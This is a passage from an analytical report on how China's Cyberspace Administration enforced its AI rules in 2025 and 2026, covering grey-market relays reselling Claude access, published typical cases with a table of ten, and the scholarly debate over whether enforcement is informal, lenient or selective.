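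Relays also go offline quickly in normal times. In a survey described in the same article, a security team rechecked a group of relays after half a year and found more than 70 per cent of the domains dead. At a steady rate, about 45 per cent would be lost in three months. If the survey mostly predates the crackdown, perhaps two thirds or more of the summer's closures would have happened anyway. Many sites last only one to three months and then return under a new domain, so a dead domain may not mean that the business has closed.

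The third cause certainly applied that summer. Anthropic stepped up its detection of users in China who reached Claude through indirect channels, according to *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026). To a customer, a relay that has lost its accounts looks much the same as one the authorities have closed.

Cyberspace offices probably closed some relays, since 脑极体 reports that both they and the police stepped up action in 2026. But the published accounts do not identify a relay that the CAC closed that summer, and the CAC did not list relays separately in its campaign totals. Some operators have tried to become legal. One told Meng that his supplier now accepts only resellers with an internet service licence, which requires at least RMB 1 million in registered capital. He also said he was building a new platform with authorised models.

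Others sell access to Claude from regular offices. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* described a building in Beijing's Haidian district where, according to one occupant, six of the roughly 30 tenants were in this business.

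## Published cases and the debate over informal pressure

### What a typical case contains

A "typical case" is an account of a violation and its sanction that the CAC publishes to warn other companies. Most are one paragraph long. The CAC gives the company's province and line of business but replaces its name with a phrase such as "a certain technology company in Sichuan". It then describes what officials found, lists the rules the company broke and reports what action officials took.

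The CAC usually leaves out the size of any fine as well as the name. It also tends to cite whole laws instead of specific articles and to omit the date of the decision, so readers can't work out which range of penalties the office applied. Readers also can't check later whether a removed app came back.

Other Chinese regulators publish more. In February 2026 the State Administration for Market Regulation, which polices advertising and competition, published five cases of unfair competition involving AI, with the companies' full names, according to Merits & Tree. In October 2025 it published fines against two companies that used AI in false advertisements. One paid RMB 1.2 million for inventing the "inheritors" of a traditional remedy, and the other paid RMB 200,000 for imitating a famous presenter, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025). The CAC once named the face-swapping app Reface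 in a quarterly report, according to the South China Morning Post's *Censorship sweep punishes deepfake app Reface and online school Xueersi*. The CAC still names large companies such as ByteDance, so it probably chooses to withhold small companies' names, perhaps to spare them lasting damage.

Companies can learn a lot from an anonymous case. In its account of a Sichuan mini-program, the CAC listed each missing label: the visible notice on generated content, the provider's name or code and the content number in the metadata, and the visible notice on files that users exported. Developers can use this as a checklist. It also shows them that inspectors check exported files as well as on-screen content.

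*Chinese Regulators Publish New Model Cases on Network Data Security Protection* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, also treats eight cases from the CAC's Shanghai office as practical guidance on how regulators interpret the law. But such cases do not bind other offices, which may treat other companies differently.

### AI cases from September 2025 to early September 2026

On 16 September 2025 the CAC published ten cases, one of which concerned AI (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration of China published typical network security cases*, 2025). A company in Zhejiang ran an app that swapped faces in photographs and videos. The company had neither completed a safety assessment nor labelled the results, and the authorities ordered app stores to remove the app. Merits & Tree told clients that the case made clear that assessment must come before launch and that labels are compulsory.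 Most of the other cases that Xinhua (2025) described involved ordinary security and privacy failures, such as a data leak at a medical laboratory.

The list of 12 February 2026 covered people who used AI rather than the companies that provided it. The CAC described five groups of accounts and online shops and published their full names. Some had posted unlabelled videos of dogs rescuing babies or of fires that never happened. Others had cloned celebrities' faces and voices to sell New Year greetings, and one group sold tools and tutorials for removing AI labels. The labelling rules require users to declare AI-generated content when they post it, and ban anyone from helping others remove the labels.

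TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026) reports that the action behind this list covered 13,421 accounts and more than 543,000 items of content. Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, called it the first major enforcement action disclosed since labels became mandatory. It was the first large action against users, but the CAC had announced measures against a group of unlabelled apps in November 2025.

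The list of 2 September 2026 had seven groups, six of them made up of social media accounts. This time the CAC masked part of each name. The accounts had used AI to turn classic novels into lurid nonsense, to fake disasters, to impersonate public figures or to make disturbing cartoons for children. For each group, the CAC reported that the accounts had been handled "according to law and agreement". "Agreement" refers to the platforms' terms of service, so a platform may have closed or restricted an account without an office issuing a penalty.

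The seventh group consisted of four AI services with pornographic or otherwise harmful chatbot characters. The CAC threatened to penalize services that refused to correct the problem, but did not report having sanctioned these four. The CAC can therefore use a typical case to warn of future penalties as well as to report past ones.

### The ten cases of 15 September 2026

The next table lists AI cases alongside others. Local offices ordered nine of the ten companies and institutions to correct their violations. The exception was the Sichuan company, which had to take its mini-program offline. The table shows the violations and the other measures that the CAC reported.

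| Violator | Violation | Measures besides a correction order |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai electronics company | Weak passwords since 2020; attackers planted malicious code on its website | Fine |
| Beijing network company | Employee hid a malicious program in an app with about 350,000 users | Fine; employee's case sent to the police |
| Anhui data company | Theft of more than 2,400 internal files through a software flaw | Warning and fine; separate fine on a manager |
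| Henan hospital | 700 security flaws still present after an earlier correction order | Warning and fine; separate fine on a manager |
| Guangdong software company | Device open to access without a login; unencrypted personal data | Warning |
| Zhejiang information technology company | Running app that demanded unnecessary permissions | Warning |
| Chongqing property company | More than 5,000 face records collected without proper consent | Warning and fine |
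| Shanghai technology company | Excessive data collection and illegal transfers abroad since 2022 | Fine |
| Sichuan technology company | AI mini-program without labels or a safety assessment | Order to take the program offline |
| Jiangsu technology company | Websites relaying several AI models without a safety assessment | Warning; order to deal strictly with those responsible |

Six of the eight cases without AI led to fines, but neither of the two AI cases did. This suggests that offices rarely fine an AI company for skipping a safety assessment or a label. One explanation is that the two AI cases had a weaker legal basis, since they rested only on ministry-level rules.

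The seriousness of the violations may explain the contrast just as well. In most of the cases with fines, someone had broken into a system, stolen files or gathered sensitive data on a large scale. The hospital had lost no data, as far as the CAC reported, but it had failed to finish repairs that an office had already ordered. In the AI cases, the CAC mentioned only a risk to content security. The Guangdong software company, which had created a risk without any reported theft, also received only a warning.

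The sample also includes only two AI cases. If the six fines had been assigned at random among the ten cases, there would have been about a 13 per cent chance that neither AI company was fined.

The CAC also chose the cases deliberately. Its introduction names eight kinds of violation, and the list gives one or two examples of each. The list contains six fines and six warnings, whereas offices across the country issued more than three warnings for every fine in 2025. The CAC apparently prefers to publish its tougher cases, so it would have had a reason to include a fine against an AI company. The absence of one is therefore slightly stronger evidence that the CAC had no such case to publish.

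In the Jiangsu case, the CAC described the websites as an "API relay", the same kind of business that many operators abandoned that summer. It did not say whether the models were foreign. The office warned the company and told it to correct the violation, but the CAC reported no closure, so running a relay does not always lead to being shut down.

### The argument that enforcement is soft

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor then at the University of Hong Kong, gave the best-known account of China's lenience towards AI companies. In a newspaper column, Zhang (2023) predicted that regulation would be "an enabler, rather than an impediment" for these companies in the short term. *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang 2024) described a "strategic lenient approach" and argued that the new AI rules offered "little protective value to the Chinese public".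 In her view, the rules served mainly as a signal to industry and local governments that Beijing wanted AI to grow.

Zhang's main reason is the state's stake in the industry. The government makes AI policy, invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, and so "lacks a strong commitment to impose strict regulation". American limits on chip exports and the weak economy after early 2023 made it even more reluctant to burden its own companies. Zhang also thought harms such as job losses and discrimination did not yet threaten political stability. The state's stake also makes companies dependent on it for money, data and contracts, so an official's request may be enough to make them change a product, without any penalty.

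Fujio Kawashima, a law professor at Kobe University, puts more weight on discretion and unwritten orders. Kawashima (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, finds that the draft AI rules of April 2023 would have let the CAC intervene against almost any provider at its discretion. The draft required output to reflect "core socialist values" and providers to guarantee that training data was true, accurate, objective and diverse. No developer could be sure of meeting such a standard. The final rules favoured innovation much more and softened the demands on data, but kept the duty to uphold socialist values.

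Kawashima gives the treatment of ChatGPT as his example of an unwritten order. According to press reports he cites, the authorities told Tencent and the payments company Ant Group in February 2023 to keep it off their platforms. Kawashima found no published provision that put this ban into law, and he points out that Article 20 of the Interim Measures assumes that foreign services may reach Chinese users. Yet in early 2025 he believed the ban was still in force in practice. The authorities had also told companies to report their own chatbots before launch. Kawashima thinks the Interim Measures incorporated that instruction, so an informal demand in this field may become a formal duty within months.

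Local economic interests may also soften enforcement. Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024), in *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, argue that Chinese control looks centralised but in practice leaves room for regional competition and local growth. If they are right, a city that wants to attract AI companies has a reason to correct them quietly. But their paper compares legal systems and does not examine how local offices decide cases.

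The filing system also supports the argument. Zhang calls the safety assessment a licensing requirement because a company must complete it before launch. A CAC office that can delay a launch has less need to fine the company afterwards, and a company that expects to file another model has a strong reason to cooperate over the current one. Few fines may therefore mean that the CAC exercised its control before launch.

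### Objections from other analysts

Some lawyers see a change since Zhang wrote. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide covering developments in 2026, reports that authorities have moved from writing rules to "active supervision". The number of AI products handled rose fourfold from the first phase of the 2025 campaign to the first phase of the 2026 campaign, which gives this view some support, though law firms have a commercial interest in making enforcement sound serious.

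Figures for accounts also rose, but are harder to interpret. In November 2025 the CAC said that platforms had punished more than 11,000 accounts for impersonation (Jiang, 2025, *China moves against AI-generated misleading marketing content*). OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), a partly machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, gives a figure of 98,000 for unlabelled content by May 2026. This total is hard to reconcile with the 26,000 accounts that the CAC reported for the first phase of its campaign in July, so the two probably cover different periods or violations.

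Chinese scholars also defend the system as a quick response to specific problems. In a China Daily article, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan says the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms combine filing, safety assessment, risk monitoring and enforcement. Graham Webster, a China specialist at Stanford, told The New York Times for its article *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* that Chinese regulators expect AI to transform society and think "the state should guide how it is transformative". On that view, the state can both promote and control the industry.

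According to The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech*, Angela Zhang expects regulation in China to move from a relaxed phase to a suddenly strict one and back again, as it did for Alibaba and Tencent. By late 2025 her institute was summarising her view of China's approach as "more volatile and business-friendly" than America's (Zhang (2025), in *Let a Thousand AI Regimes Bloom*). The stricter campaigns of 2026 therefore fit her theory, but a theory that allows for both leniency and crackdowns is difficult to disprove.

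Much of this disagreement comes from treating three claims as one: that enforcement is informal, that it is lenient and that it is selective. An informal measure can be harsher than a formal one, since it can ruin a product and a formal measure may cost a company nothing.

### Is enforcement informal?

The claim is too broad for internet enforcement as a whole. Summonses outnumbered fines by about eleven to one in 2025, but warnings are formal penalties too, and counting them brings the ratio below three to one. Closures also count against the claim. According to DLA Piper, the CAC and the industry ministry shut down 10,946 websites or revoked their licences in 2024, almost as many as the 11,159 that offices summoned. Some of the 10,946 may have had no operator to summon, so the comparison is weak evidence of how offices treat established companies.

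The record on AI is mixed. ByteDance and the Jiangsu relay company received warnings, and Chongqing's regulators penalised four AI providers. But in the Zhejiang face-swap case, the authorities gave their order to the app stores, and the CAC reported no penalty against the company. The CAC also uses summonses and orders to discipline staff in cases that don't involve AI. In September 2025 it used both against platforms that had filled their trending lists with celebrity gossip and other unwelcome material, according to Bird & Bird.

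The best evidence for informal pressure comes from products that companies withdrew without a known penalty. When the rules on AI companions took effect in July 2026, Alibaba's Qianwen ended its companion service at once. ByteDance's Doubao, which had about 345 million monthly users, gave people three months to move their data to another ByteDance app. Tencent's Yuanbao had already closed its service on 30 June. Roeingh's *Love, Simulated* (2026) treats these closures as proof that China had enforced its rules. Yet it also contrasts China with Europe, where an Italian regulator had fined the operator of the companion app Replika €5 million, and describes only Europe as having concrete enforcement practice. Both descriptions make sense if the Chinese rules changed companies' behaviour before any regulator had to impose a sanction.

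### Is enforcement lenient?

No CAC office appears to have published the amount of a fine for breaking the AI rules. The CAC removed the fine from the Interim Measures before issuing them, and its offices can't impose a fine that the law does not provide. The lack of published fines therefore supports Zhang's view of the rules more than it shows that local officials are lenient towards AI companies.

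The market regulator's RMB 1.2 million fine shows that Chinese agencies will impose large fines over the misuse of AI when they have the legal power. It is weaker evidence of how they treat AI companies, because the fined company was selling a remedy and the state had less of a stake in its success than in that of AI companies. Other agencies do act against the AI industry, however. In September 2025 the police announced a penalty against an AI training data supplier that had processed faces and other biometric data without first assessing the privacy risks, according to Merits & Tree. Judging China's strictness by the CAC alone would miss such cases.

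Removal may also hurt far more than a fine, because a successful app could quickly earn back a fine under the companion rules but can't easily gain new users outside the stores. Zhang recounts that even ByteDance had its news app Toutiao temporarily removed from Chinese app stores in April 2018 over inappropriate content, and that the authorities made the company add human oversight to its algorithms. The 2026 warnings over missing labels were mild by comparison for a company of that size.

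Sanctions on individuals are another possible sign of strictness, but the evidence for them is stronger outside AI, where the offices in Anhui and Henan fined managers personally. In the Jiangsu AI case, the CAC reported only an order to deal strictly with those responsible.

### Is enforcement selective?

The published cases give only weak evidence that selective enforcement favours certain companies. The Zhejiang face-swap app and the Sichuan mini-program lacked both labels and a safety assessment, and both went offline. As far as the notices show, the Jiangsu relay lacked only the assessment, and ByteDance's products lacked only effective labels. Both companies received warnings. The offices may have reserved removal for services with both faults, regardless of company size.

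This pattern rests on four cases, and others may not fit it. In 2024, Chongqing's office made a small studio disable its ChatGPT service solely because it lacked the assessment, though a reseller of ChatGPT had little hope of passing one. Some apps in the November 2025 labelling action were also removed from app stores, and the CAC did not explain why they fared worse than ByteDance's apps five months later.

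The evidence that the CAC chooses cases by subject is stronger. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC state-centric AI governance weakens protection of rights* describes information control as a core requirement of the Chinese system, and Zhang attributes early AI regulation mainly to fear of losing control over public debate. The published AI cases mostly concern false information, impersonation, pornography, missing labels and services that skipped a safety assessment. The Interim Measures also ban discrimination and require respect for intellectual property, but no AI entry in the four lists shows a company being punished for breaking either rule.

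In February 2026 several Hollywood studios alleged that ByteDance's video model Seedance 2.0 had copied their films and characters on a large scale, according to Merits & Tree. Two months later the CAC announced action against ByteDance, but over labels rather than copyright. Copyright is mainly a matter for the courts and other agencies, so the focus on labels may reflect the division of work within the Chinese state as much as the CAC's own priorities.
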